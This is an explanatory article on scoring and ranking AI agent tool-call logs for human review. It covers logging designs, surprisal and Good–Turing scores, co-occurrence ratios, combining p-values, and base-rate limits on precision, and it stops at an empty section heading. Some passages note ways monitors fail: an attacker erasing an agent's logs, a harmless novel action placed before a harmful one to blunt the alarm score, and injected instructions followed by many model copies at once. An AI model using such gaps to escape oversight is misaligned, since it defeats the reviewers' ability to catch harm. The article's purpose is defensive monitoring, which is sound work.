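# Anomaly detection and risk ranking in logs of AI agent actions

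## What an agent's action log contains and what it means to rank it

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a dataset that fit poorly with the rest. Banks use it on card payments, and network administrators use it on logins. Applied to AI agents, it means scoring each logged action, or each run of actions, by how unusual it looks. Busy agents produce far more log entries than people will read, so risk ranking orders the same actions by how likely they are to be harmful and how much harm they could do, which lets a few reviewers start with the riskiest.

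In this field, an agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text, so a program around it supplies a list of tools (read a file, search a database, send an email). When the model writes a tool's name and arguments, the program runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or the program ends the loop. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging such activity, gives emailing a colleague and making a financial transaction on the user's behalf as examples of agent actions.

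A model's text affects things outside the model through tool calls, so these are the natural thing to log. An action record is the log entry for one action, usually one tool call. A session is all the records of one agent's run on one task; papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. Here is an example from an invented morning at a small company where one agent works for several employees.

| No. | Session | Time | Agent, model version | On behalf of | Tool | Arguments | Result |
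|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 09:02:11 | office-agent, 4.2 | A. Rao | read_email | message 8812 | Halden Ltd gives new bank details |
| 2 | 311 | 09:02:19 | office-agent, 4.2 | A. Rao | update_supplier | Halden Ltd; new account number | saved |
| 3 | 312 | 09:14:03 | office-agent, 4.2 | B. Ito | convert_encoding | 1998 price list; old Japanese format | 212 lines converted |
| 4 | 313 | 09:20:47 | office-agent, 4.2 | C. Lund | restart_server | test-07; ticket: none | restarted |
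| 5 | 314 | 09:31:02 | office-agent, 4.3 | D. Mora | search_contacts | "Brandt, Lyon" | no match |
| 6 | 314 | 09:31:09 | office-agent, 4.3 | D. Mora | search_contacts | "Brandt" | no match |

The actor of a record is whoever the log names as having acted. For an agent's action, this includes the agent, its model version, and the person or other agent it acts for. The tool name, the time and the length of a response are metadata about the call, while the text of the arguments and results is content. The session number links the new account number in record 2 to the email in record 1. Without it, record 2 would look like an ordinary edit to a supplier's file.

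*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a longer list of what a record should connect: the initiating request, the permission scope, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched, the timestamp, and any validation or escalation. The invented log has no columns for permission or policy, and many real designs also lack them.

### Two ways of collecting records

A developer can put recording code inside the agent's own software, using function wrappers or the agent framework's callbacks to write an entry whenever the model or a tool runs. Alternatively, a separate component between the agent and its tools, such as a gateway that every call must pass through, can copy the traffic. Wang, Sun and colleagues call the first method integrated instrumentation and the second boundary interception in their survey of 90 studies, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (dated November 2026). They report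 that instrumentation dominates and that only a few systems combine the two.

Logging code inside the agent has direct access to the session, the plan and the parent task, but it covers only the software that someone has instrumented. If the agent launches a script and the script downloads a file, that code may log the launch and miss the download. Interception from outside the agent can catch the download. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, attaches probes to the operating system's kernel and to the layer that encrypts network traffic, so it records both the model's messages and their effects on the machine. However, a network request intercepted from outside contains little information about which agent, session or user it belongs to, so someone has to match it up afterwards.

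Security is another reason to keep the recorder outside the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence. The usual defence is append-only storage with hash chaining, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the chain. But the chain cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore holds that an operator can test a log for completeness only against a second record that the agent does not write, and that this test cannot detect events that neither record covers.

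OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the operation that caused it. Linked spans form a trace, in which a tool call's span points back to the agent run that led to it. For a tool call, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, require an operation name, recommend the tool's name and a call identifier, and call for an error type if the call fails. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A tool call has no listed field for the user or for permission. The agent's identifier, its version and the conversation number are fields of the enclosing agent span.

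A team that keeps these defaults would therefore learn that update_supplier ran at 09:02:19, but not which supplier or account number it involved. OpenTelemetry deliberately leaves this content out by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. For production systems with those concerns, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping only a reference on the span. The conventions still had the status "Development" in April, and by June the project had moved the fields to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, so details may have changed since.

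The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way for agents to use outside tools. Each call travels from a host program through a client to a server that offers the tools, and someone can record it in a uniform format at any of these stages, whatever the tool does. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39, according to the version history by Greptime (2026), a database vendor. The agent's own instrumentation and the MCP instrumentation may both trace the same call, and a scoring program that doesn't check for duplicates will then count one action as two.

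### What the logs leave out

Sixteen of the 90 studies in the survey are mainly about how to produce logs. These commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and execution context. Permissions are recorded less often, and in their discussion Wang and colleagues name only three of the sixteen as recording information about authorisation. One of the three links delegation and authorisation to actions at a shared gateway, and another records the source agent, the receiving agent and access-related attributes.

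It is harder to say how often logs capture delegated identity (the person or agent on whose behalf an action happened), because the survey does not measure it separately. The survey counts handoffs between agents as communication, and it does not accept an agent's identity alone as permission information. It does report that existing designs preserve the relations between participants inconsistently once an action crosses from one agent or component to another. These findings describe systems that researchers built and published, which may differ from what companies run. OpenTelemetry's tool span has no user field, however, which suggests that practice is no better.

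The gap exists because any recorder can capture the time and result of a call as the program runs, but a permission appears in the record only if someone designs the system to attach it. Later analysis cannot fill the gap. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the reconstruction is an inference, which a reviewer would be wrong to treat as a log entry.

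This is why the survey warns that "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence." Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question. Record 4 is enough to establish whether the server restarted, but not, by itself, whether the agent was allowed to restart it, and adding columns for token counts and latency would not help. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this into a rule: a claim that the agent follows a policy needs the policy's text and the version in force at the time, and if a required field is absent, the right answer is "undecidable". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that when people and AI systems work together, many serious failures come from muddled delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and timestamps does not show.

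Logging everything creates problems of its own, because a complete log may hold personal data, the agent's intermediate reasoning and details of its access credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such a log a high-value target. As future work, Wang and colleagues propose withholding one type of record at a time and checking whether the analysis still works, to find the smallest set of records that suffices for a given purpose.

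Some operators in the European Union will have to keep logs. The AI Act's *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Under the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the logging requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial edition that the Future of Life Institute runs.

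### Rare, forbidden, failed and harmful

People use "anomalous" loosely, and four different judgements hide behind the word. The invented log contains a pure case of each.

Suppose record 3 shows the agent converting a file from an old Japanese format for the first time. The action is rare, but the agent had permission, the conversion worked, and it harmed no one.

In record 4, the agent broke a company rule that requires a ticket before any restart. But it restarts idle test servers this way every day, this restart succeeded, and no one was using the machine.

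In session 314, the agent failed its task, which was to find a phone number for D. Mora. Searches find nothing a dozen times a week, the agent is allowed to search the contacts, and Mora lost a minute.

The action in record 2 is harmful because the email in record 1 was forged, and the company's next payment to Halden Ltd will go to a thief. Yet the agent changes supplier details forty times a week, company policy allows it to do so when an employee asks, and it completed exactly the task A. Rao gave it.

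A rarity score would rank record 3 first and record 2 near the bottom. A rule checker would flag record 4, and an error count would flag session 314. None of these methods would find the theft. These cases are hand-picked, and in practice the four overlap, since an agent that does damage may well use an unfamiliar tool or break a written rule in the process. The case for anomaly detection as a safety measure depends on how much they overlap, which is an empirical question. Someone has to show that reviewing unusual records finds more harm than reviewing the same number of records picked at random.

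The research literature sometimes groups these judgements together. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list nine studies under execution anomaly detection, of which two look for failed executions, five for safety risks, and two for both. A detector's success at spotting agents stuck in a loop is not evidence that it can spot sabotage. Wang and colleagues do separate anomaly detection from failure diagnosis, requirement checks, and security or privacy assessments, and they note that the same execution can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another.

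### A ranked queue and how to measure it

A typical detector compares each new record or session with a baseline, a statistical description of past behaviour, and produces an anomaly score that measures how poorly the two match. Past behaviour is an unreliable guide for agents because their tasks and models keep changing; session 314, for example, already ran on a newer version. A high score does not mean that anything is wrong. A risk ranking must also account for what the action could do, so a changed bank account belongs above a converted price list even if the price list is far more unusual.

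The output is a queue because the log does not contain the fact needed to judge the record. Whether record 2 is theft depends on who wrote the email, which a reviewer finds out by telephoning Halden Ltd. The ranking helps the reviewer decide whom to telephone first. A queue also suits reviewers because they have a review budget, the number of records or sessions they can examine in a given period, and can read down the queue until it runs out.

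To measure how good a queue is, we need cases where the truth is known, and we must decide which of the four judgements counts as "bad". Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, and a detector flags the 50 sessions with the highest scores.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 8 of 50, or 16%. Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 42 of 990, or about 4.2%. Even with a false-positive rate this small, about five in every six flags are wrong, and precision gets worse as bad sessions get rarer.

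All three numbers change with the cut-off. Flagging 100 sessions instead of 50 can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten harmful and 990 harmless sessions make 9,900 pairs, and with an AUROC of 0.95 the harmful session has the higher score in 9,405 of them. Even at this high AUROC, a harmful session has on average about 50 harmless ones ahead of it in the queue, and a team that can read only 20 sessions may never reach it.

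Outside an experiment, some values in the table are unknown. Reviewers who open the 50 flagged sessions can calculate the precision, but not the recall, because they don't know about the two harmful sessions among the other 950. They can estimate recall only by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged sessions, most of which will be harmless.

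## Theory: scoring a record by actor, timing and rare combinations

The scores used to order such a queue date back to research on computer break-ins. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) starts from the hypothesis that people who break into a computer, or abuse their access to it, have to use it in abnormal ways. A log of the computer's use should therefore show the abuse, even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before. Each audit record in the model has six parts: the subject who acts, the action, the object it affects, any exception condition (such as a refusal), the resources it consumes, and the time. In this form, record 4 of the invented log reads: office-agent, restart_server, test-07, no exception, three seconds of processor time, 09:20:47.

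Denning's model also keeps profiles, which are statistical descriptions of what a subject normally does to an object, such as how often a user opens a file and how long they wait between openings. The system compares each new record with the matching profile, reports the record if it fits poorly, and updates the profile. A record in her model names only one subject, but an agent's action has at least two candidates, the agent and the person it works for. The score depends on which of them the profile describes.

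### Who acted

Suppose office-agent has made 4,000 calls, and 160 of them changed a supplier's details. The estimated chance that its next call does the same is 4%. Surprisal turns this chance into a score:

surprisal = −log₂ P(action | actor)

The bar means "given". Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the action is half as likely. An action that an actor takes half the time scores 1 bit, a supplier change by office-agent scores 4.6, and an action with a 1 in 1,024 chance scores 10. Because the probability depends on the actor, a server restart can score 1 bit for a maintenance agent and 12 for an agent that handles invoices.

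If an agent has never taken an action before, the action's count is zero, so its estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. Every first use of a tool would therefore go to the top of the queue. Gutflaish, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) warn in *Temporal Anomaly Detection* that a database monitor built this way will raise many false alarms. First-time actions are common. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) examines logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the test period contained 11,418 pairings of user and destination computer that were absent from the training period. Some of these may have come from attacks that a security team was staging on the network at the time, but 3,401 involved a new user or computer, which happens whenever someone joins or a machine is added.

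Good–Turing estimation gives a better figure. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the estimator in words, as the fraction of a sample made up of elements that appear exactly once. For an agent's log:

P(next action is new) ≈ actions taken exactly once ÷ all actions

This works because a record drawn at random from the log can be treated as the next to arrive. It would be new exactly when its action occurs nowhere else in the log, that is, when the action is a singleton. The share of records with singleton actions therefore estimates how often a new record will contain a new action.

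Office-agent has 20 singletons among its 4,000 calls, so the estimated chance that its next call is a new action is 0.5%, and a new action scores 7.6 bits. Another agent in the company, which only matches invoices to orders, has 2 singletons in 4,000 calls. Its estimate is 0.05%, so a new action scores 11 bits. The first use of a tool is ten times as unusual for the invoice agent, but a rule that flagged every first use would treat both agents the same.

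The result depends heavily on what counts as an action. If an action is a tool's name and full arguments, almost nothing repeats. With 3,900 singletons in 4,000 calls, the chance of a new action is 97.5%, so a new action scores only 0.04 bits. The score is then useless and raises no alarms. If an action is the tool's name alone, a new bank account for Halden Ltd looks the same as a correction to its street address. Denning's pairing of action and object suggests something in between, such as update_supplier with "bank account".

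Mahoney and Chan (2003) ran into the same problem in *Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic*. Their program, LERAD, learns which values a field of network traffic normally takes under given conditions. It then drops any rule whose list of values is still growing during a validation period, because that rule would keep producing false alarms. The list of client computer addresses kept growing in this way. Over 24,000 client addresses appeared in the traffic of a university server, compared with 29 in the training data of a widely used simulated benchmark. If a team builds its baseline on simulated tasks, new values can therefore seem far rarer than they are.

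Mixing plain counts with Good–Turing can give an action taken once before a higher score than one never taken. By plain counting, an action that office-agent has taken once before has a probability of 1 in 4,000, or 12 bits, while a never-seen action gets 0.5%, or 7.6 bits. But 0.5% is the chance of *some* new action, and 1 in 4,000 is the chance of one particular old action. A p-value, the probability of something at least this unusual if behaviour is normal, makes the two comparable. For a new action it is 0.5%. For an action taken once before, it is 0.5% plus the chance of all the once-taken actions together. Good–Turing estimates this chance from the actions taken exactly twice, since removing one record of such an action leaves it with a single occurrence. With 15 such actions, which fill 30 of the 4,000 records, the chance is 0.75%. The p-value is then 1.25%, or 6.3 bits, so the never-seen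 action scores higher, as it should.

The 0.5% is a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing at about 0.61/n for n independent samples. For 4,000 calls, this means a typical error of up to 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the estimate itself. The error will be smaller for most logs, but estimates from small counts are still unreliable. The invoice agent could easily have had 1 singleton or 4 by chance instead of 2, which would change its score to 12 bits or 10. With no singletons the surprisal is infinite again, so a working system needs to set a minimum probability. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can guarantee that its relative error will shrink as the sample grows unless one assumes something about the underlying distribution.

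An agent's calls are not independent samples. An agent that finds a new tool useful may call it six times in one session, so the tool doesn't count as a singleton even though it appeared in only one session. Counting each action once per session removes much of this distortion.

### Actors with little history

An agent deployed yesterday has almost no profile. Defining actors narrowly causes a similar problem. If 40 employees share office-agent and each agent-employee pair has its own profile, each profile draws on only about 100 of the 4,000 calls.

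The usual remedy is to use data from peers. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) explains that people with similar roles in an organisation tend to behave similarly, so a system can compare a new computer user with others in similar roles. One technique, Poisson factorisation, is common in recommender systems. It gives each user scores on several hidden features, which may correspond to things like job title or department, and gives each computer scores on matching features. To get the expected number of logins by a user on a computer, it multiplies their scores on each pair of matching features and adds up the results. The method infers the groups from the data, so nobody has to define them by hand.

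A simpler version blends the two histories:

P(action | actor) = (own count + k × peers' rate) ÷ (own calls + k)

Here k is the number of calls after which an agent's own history weighs as much as that of its peers. Suppose k is 100 and the peers restart a server in 2% of their calls. For a new agent with 20 calls and no restarts, the estimate is 2 ÷ 120, or 1.7%, and a restart scores 5.9 bits. After 2,000 calls without a restart, the agent's own history outweighs that of its peers, so the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.1%, and a restart scores 10 bits.

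It is less obvious who an agent's peers are. They could be other agents with the same tools and instructions, the same agent working for other people in the department, or the previous version of the model. Session 314 ran on version 4.3, so the history of version 4.2 is a natural starting point. But if the new version works differently, all its sessions will look odd at once. Copies of one model are also weak peers because they can all make the same mistake at the same time, which human colleagues seldom do. If ten copies read the same document containing malicious instructions, they may all follow them, and the harmful action will then be normal for the group.

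### When it acted

The hour of an action carries little information about an agent, because it mostly depends on when a person sends a request, a scheduled job starts or another agent hands over a task. The hour is still informative about people. A request from A. Rao's account at three in the morning is suspicious because Rao should be asleep.

When activity does follow the clock, it makes sense to compare it with what is usual at that time. Gutflaish and colleagues worked with two months of accesses to a live database, at about 20,000 events an hour. They fitted a model of which users open which tables and used it to calculate each hour's surprisal, a measure of how improbable that hour's accesses were. They then trained a second model to predict the surprisal from features such as the time of day, the day of the week and the previous hour's surprisal. The anomaly score is the difference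 between the predicted and actual surprisal. If an ordinary hour has 900 bits of surprisal and an hour on a software release day has 1,400, then 1,400 bits is normal on a release day but worth investigating on a quiet Sunday. A difference in either direction counts, so an hour that is far more predictable than usual also scores high.

For the agent itself, the call rate, the gaps between calls and the delay since the triggering request are better measures than the hour of day. The call rate can be scored with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently at a constant average rate. With a mean of m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!. Office-agent averages 5 calls per working minute, and in one minute it makes 18. Adding up the formula for 18, 19, 20 and so on gives the probability of 18 or more calls, which is about 5 in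 a million (17.5 bits), or about once in 185,000 working minutes.

This figure is far too small, because agents call tools in bursts. An agent may spend a minute composing a long answer and then open fifteen files in a row. Suppose office-agent averages 4 calls in 90% of its working minutes and 14 in the remaining 10%, when it is processing a batch of files. The overall mean is still 5, but the chance of 18 or more calls in a minute is 1.7%, more than 3,000 times the Poisson figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the batch minutes, where 18 is not much above average. The agent's 4,000 calls fill 800 working minutes, so its history would contain about 14 minutes with 18 or more calls even if nothing was wrong.

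Watching for longer may not give a reliable average rate. Mahoney and Chan found bursts in network packets on time scales from milliseconds to weeks, and they conclude that average rates in such data can't be measured reliably. LERAD therefore scores an unexpected value by how long it has been since the last one. The score is t × n/r, where t is that time and r/n is the share of training records that brought a new value. In their worked example, n/r is 2. The first unexpected command comes after 5 steps and scores 10, a repeat 2 steps later scores 4, and a different unexpected command 1 step after that scores 2. A burst of alarms thus produces only one high score, so the reviewer has less to check. But the last command was also new, and it scored lowest only because something else unexpected had just happened. An intruder could exploit this by doing something new but harmless just before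 the harmful action.

Agent calls may be less erratic than network packets, so a team should check its own logs before it adopts either model. The simplest fix is to estimate the probability as the share of earlier working minutes with 18 or more calls, preferably minutes spent on the same kind of task. A history of 800 minutes cannot support a probability much below 1 in 800, even though the Poisson formula can produce one.

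Gaps between calls can be suspiciously long or short. For events that do follow a Poisson process with rate λ, *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) gives a p-value of e^(−λt) for a gap of at least t and 1 − e^(−λt) for a gap of at most t. At 5 calls a minute, a silence of two minutes has a p-value of about 0.00005. But the silence may only mean that a tool was slow or that a person had to approve something, so it is again safer to compare the gap with the agent's own past gaps than to rely on the formula. A gap too short for the model to have written the next call suggests that a script made the call or that the agent sent several calls at once.

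Measuring the delay since the triggering request requires a link from each call back to that request, and the invented log has no such links. With one, a reviewer could tell whether the agent changed a bank account seconds after an employee asked for it or 60 calls later. A long delay can be harmless, but the longer an agent has worked since it last heard from its user, the more of its input consists of tool results, some of which an outsider may have written.

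### What it did together

Surprisal alone would put record 3, the old price list, at the top of the queue simply because nobody had needed that tool before. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, object to this behaviour in detectors that score a record by its overall probability: they tend to pick out records with rare values, which may be of no interest. Their alternative compares how often two values occur together with how often each occurs at all:

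ratio = P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))

If a and b are unrelated, the ratio is 1. It is above 1 if they tend to occur together, and far below 1 if they rarely do.

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 sessions, 500 read customer files and 400 send email outside the company. If the two actions were unrelated, we would expect 4% of the 500 sessions, or 20, to do both. Only 1 does, so the ratio of observed to expected sessions is 0.05. Each action is routine on its own, but in this company they belong to different jobs, so the session that did both is worth reviewing.

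In bits, reading customer files scores 4.3, outside email scores 4.6, and the low ratio adds another 4.3. The total is 13.3 bits, the surprisal of a combination seen in 1 session in 10,000. If two specialised tools appear in only one session, and that session uses both, their joint surprisal is also 13.3 bits, so only the ratio distinguishes the two cases. The ratio for the tools is 10,000, because whoever needs one evidently needs the other.

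The ratio works only for actions that are fairly common. If a and b each occur in 100 of the 10,000 sessions, we would expect one session to contain both by chance, so the first such session has a ratio of 1. The ratio can therefore never flag the first session that combines two rare actions, however harmful the combination is.

The order of actions often matters too. Suppose agents both back up a folder and delete it in 600 sessions, and the backup comes first in 594 of them. The 6 sessions where the deletion came first can be distinguished only by counting ordered pairs. They are 1% of the total, so that order has a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

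A score can also take into account whether data passed from one call to the next. If an agent reads a customer file and then emails an outsider, the sequence is a concern only if the email contains the file. Checking where data came from is also the best chance of catching record 2. Suppose 100 of office-agent's 160 supplier changes replaced a bank account number. In 99 of them the new number came from an employee's message or the accounting system, and in record 2 it came from an outsider's email. The source of the number in record 2 is then a 1% event, even though the call's tool name looks routine. A program can trace data between calls by searching each call's arguments for strings from earlier results. It will find a copied account number but miss a paraphrased or encoded one. It also needs the content of the calls, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

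When a team tests many pairs, it can flag some by chance alone, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. An agent with 200 kinds of action has 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 if order counts. If the team flags a pair whenever chance would produce so odd a count less than one time in 1,000, it can expect to flag up to about 20 of the 19,900 pairs even if all the actions are unrelated. The strictest common remedy divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an overall error rate of 5% lowers the threshold for each pair to about 2.5 in a million. The customer-file pair easily meets this threshold, since the probability of 1 joint session or fewer when chance predicts 20 is about 4 in 100 million. But a pair that has never occurred together meets it only if chance predicts at least about 13 joint sessions, and for most pairs of less common actions, chance predicts fewer.

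Long sessions trigger a disproportionate share of alarms because they contain more pairs of actions. A session with 12 different actions contains 66 pairs, and one with 40 contains 780. If each pair independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of looking odd, about 6% of the 12-action sessions would contain an odd pair, compared with 54% of the 40-action sessions. A team that ranks sessions by their oddest pair therefore mostly ranks them by length, unless it compares each session only with others of similar size.

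A group of mildly odd records can also be suspicious, even if no single record stands out. Das, Schneider and Neill (2008), in *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets*, test whether any subset of the new data contains significantly more anomalies than expected from the training data. They report that the method accurately found anomalous patterns in hospital, container-shipping and network-intrusion data. In an agent's log, the subset might be all supplier changes on behalf of A. Rao since Monday. If such a group averages 2 odd records, the probability of finding 9 or more is about 0.0002 under a Poisson model.

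### Adding up the scores

A record can now have a p-value for its actor, one for its timing and one for its combinations. Fisher's method turns them into one. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces it to the 1932 edition of R. A. Fisher's statistics textbook. The method multiplies the p-values and takes −2 times the natural logarithm of the product. If behaviour is normal and the p-values are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per p-value, which makes six here. For three p-values with product q, and with S = −ln q, this works out as:

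combined p = q × (1 + S + S²/2)

The bracket is needed because a product of three fractions is small even when nothing is wrong. For example, three p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, but the combined p-value is 0.66. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, Fisher's method amounts to adding bits. Sanna Passino and Heard also combine p-values in their work on computer networks, where a model gives a predictive probability for each link.

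Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that each of the usual ways of combining p-values is the best choice against some kind of departure from normal. Fisher's method is especially sensitive to the smallest p-value, which suits a log in which a bad record may be odd in only one respect. Stouffer's method, also popular, converts each p-value to a point on the normal curve and adds the points. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) points out that the combined p-value is then exactly 1 whenever any single p-value is exactly 1. This makes Stouffer's method unsuitable for an agent's log, where the most common action always has a p-value of 1 and would override every other p-value for the record.

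According to the same paper, these methods assume that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but p-values from counts and categories generally aren't, even with exact tests. Tool names are categories, so the combined p-value for an agent's record is better used to rank records than read as a literal probability.

The independence assumption causes larger errors when it fails. Fisher's method combines two independent p-values of 0.01 into 0.001. If the second score only repeats the first in another form, the combined p-value should still be 0.01, so the method makes it ten times too small. Mahoney and Chan saw the same effect with overlapping rules in LERAD, where an unexpected word scored twice as high because two rules covered it, although it was no less likely than before. An agent's scores can easily overlap in this way, because the first use of a tool is often also the start of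 a batch job, which raises both the novelty score and the call-rate score.

### Three records from start to finish

This example uses records 2 and 3 from the invented log and adds a record 7. B. Ito has asked for the phone numbers of everyone on a trade-fair list, and record 7 is the last of 18 calls that office-agent makes to search_contacts in one minute.

For the actor score, update_supplier makes up 4% of the agent's calls. Together with all the actions that are equally common or rarer, it makes up 30%, so record 2 gets a p-value of 0.30. Record 3 is the first use of a tool, so it gets the Good–Turing estimate of 0.005. Record 7 gets 1 because searching the contacts is the agent's most common action. For timing, the p-value is the probability that a minute has at least as many calls as the record's minute, allowing for bursts. It is 0.92 for record 2, whose minute had two calls, 0.98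 for record 3, whose minute had one, and 0.017 for record 7. For combinations, record 2 gets 0.01 because the account number came from an outsider's email. Record 3 gets a neutral 1 because its tool has no past combinations to compare with. Record 7 also gets 1, since most searches take their names from an employee's list.

| Record | Actor | Timing | Combination | Total bits | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
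| 2: new bank account for Halden Ltd | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| 3: first use of convert_encoding | 0.005 | 0.98 | 1 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| 7: 18 searches in a minute | 1 | 0.017 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.23 |

The theft (record 2) narrowly ranks first, and about 7 in every 100 ordinary records would score as high. The order is also fragile. With the plain Poisson figure of 5 in a million, record 7 would have a combined p of 0.0005, and a reviewer would start with an employee's phone list. Without the content of the calls, nobody could tell where the account number came from, so record 2 would have a combination score of 1, its combined p would rise to 0.86, and it would drop to last place. Weighting by harm would give record 2 more priority, but the weights have to come from outside these scores.

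Double counting can reverse the order too. Suppose a developer adds a fourth score for "tool new to this agent", which repeats what the actor score already measures. Record 3 gets 0.005 a second time, the other two records get 1, and Fisher's method now uses eight degrees of freedom. Record 3's combined p falls from 0.10 to 0.007 and record 2's rises to 0.16, so record 3, the harmless price list, now ranks first.

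One common correction is to calculate the total bits for several thousand past records and count how many have at least as many bits as the new record. If 300 of 4,000 do, the p-value is 7.5%. This works no matter how strongly the scores depend on one another, provided that nearly all the past records were harmless. It corrects the probability but doesn't change the ranking, because a record with more bits still ranks above one with fewer. To get record 2 back above record 3, the developer has to remove the duplicate score, as Mahoney and Chan did with LERAD's redundant rules.

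## Theory: how rare events and limited reviewers decide what a ranking is worth

The theft in the last example has a combined p of 0.07, so in a log of 20,000 records, about 1,400 harmless ones would rank level with it or above it. Whether a reviewer reaches the theft depends on how rare thefts are and how many records the reviewer can read.

### Why most flags are false

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision from its recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all records that are bad:

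precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all records that are both bad and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. When bad records are rare, recall is multiplied by the base rate, which is tiny, while the false-positive rate is multiplied by 1 − base rate, which is almost 1.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the rule to computer break-ins. Its example is a site with a couple of dozen users whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the records come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, it adds about 10 false flags, and two thirds of its flags are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000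 harmless records instead, it adds about 1,000 false flags, and only about 2% of all its flags are real.

Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. At the stricter false-positive rate, a drop in recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

The imagined site has one security officer, who probably has other duties too. If an event of ten records counts as one alarm, the 1-in-1,000 false-alarm rate gives the officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about the alarms, but the evidence for this is thin. Nobody had run experiments on false alarms in intrusion detection, so *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer version from 2000, relied on studies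 of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Axelsson also called his probabilities subjective and granted that someone using a stolen account may leave traces in far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company's agents run 20,000 sessions a day, of which 2 are bad, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average, it flags 1.8 bad sessions and about 200 harmless ones a day, so its precision is about 0.9%.

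That may still be worth having. If a reviewer needs two minutes per session, the 202 flagged sessions take just under seven hours, and one full-time employee finds nearly two harmful sessions a day. If those sessions are thefts of supplier payments, the salary is probably well spent. Axelsson's worry about attention still applies, because this employee reads 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

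Precision figures from published tests can be badly misleading here, because bad cases are usually common in the test data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*) tested detectors for failed tasks on simulated customer-service agents. In one set, 144 of 165 runs had failed, and their combined detector had a precision of 98%. Using the formula above with its recall of 63% and false-positive rate of 10%, they calculated that precision would fall to 25% if 1 run in 20 failed, and to 6% if 1 in 100 did. At 2 in 20,000, about 1 flag in 1,600 would be a real failure.

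For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so depends on the base rate. This makes detectors easier to compare, but a company with 20,000 sessions a day would get up to 2,000 false flags daily at that rate.

A detector's false-positive rate may also change on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10% on an agent benchmark, but the main detectors' rates were 19% to 20% on the test cases. When precision is low, doubling the false-positive rate roughly halves precision.

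### Adding a second stage

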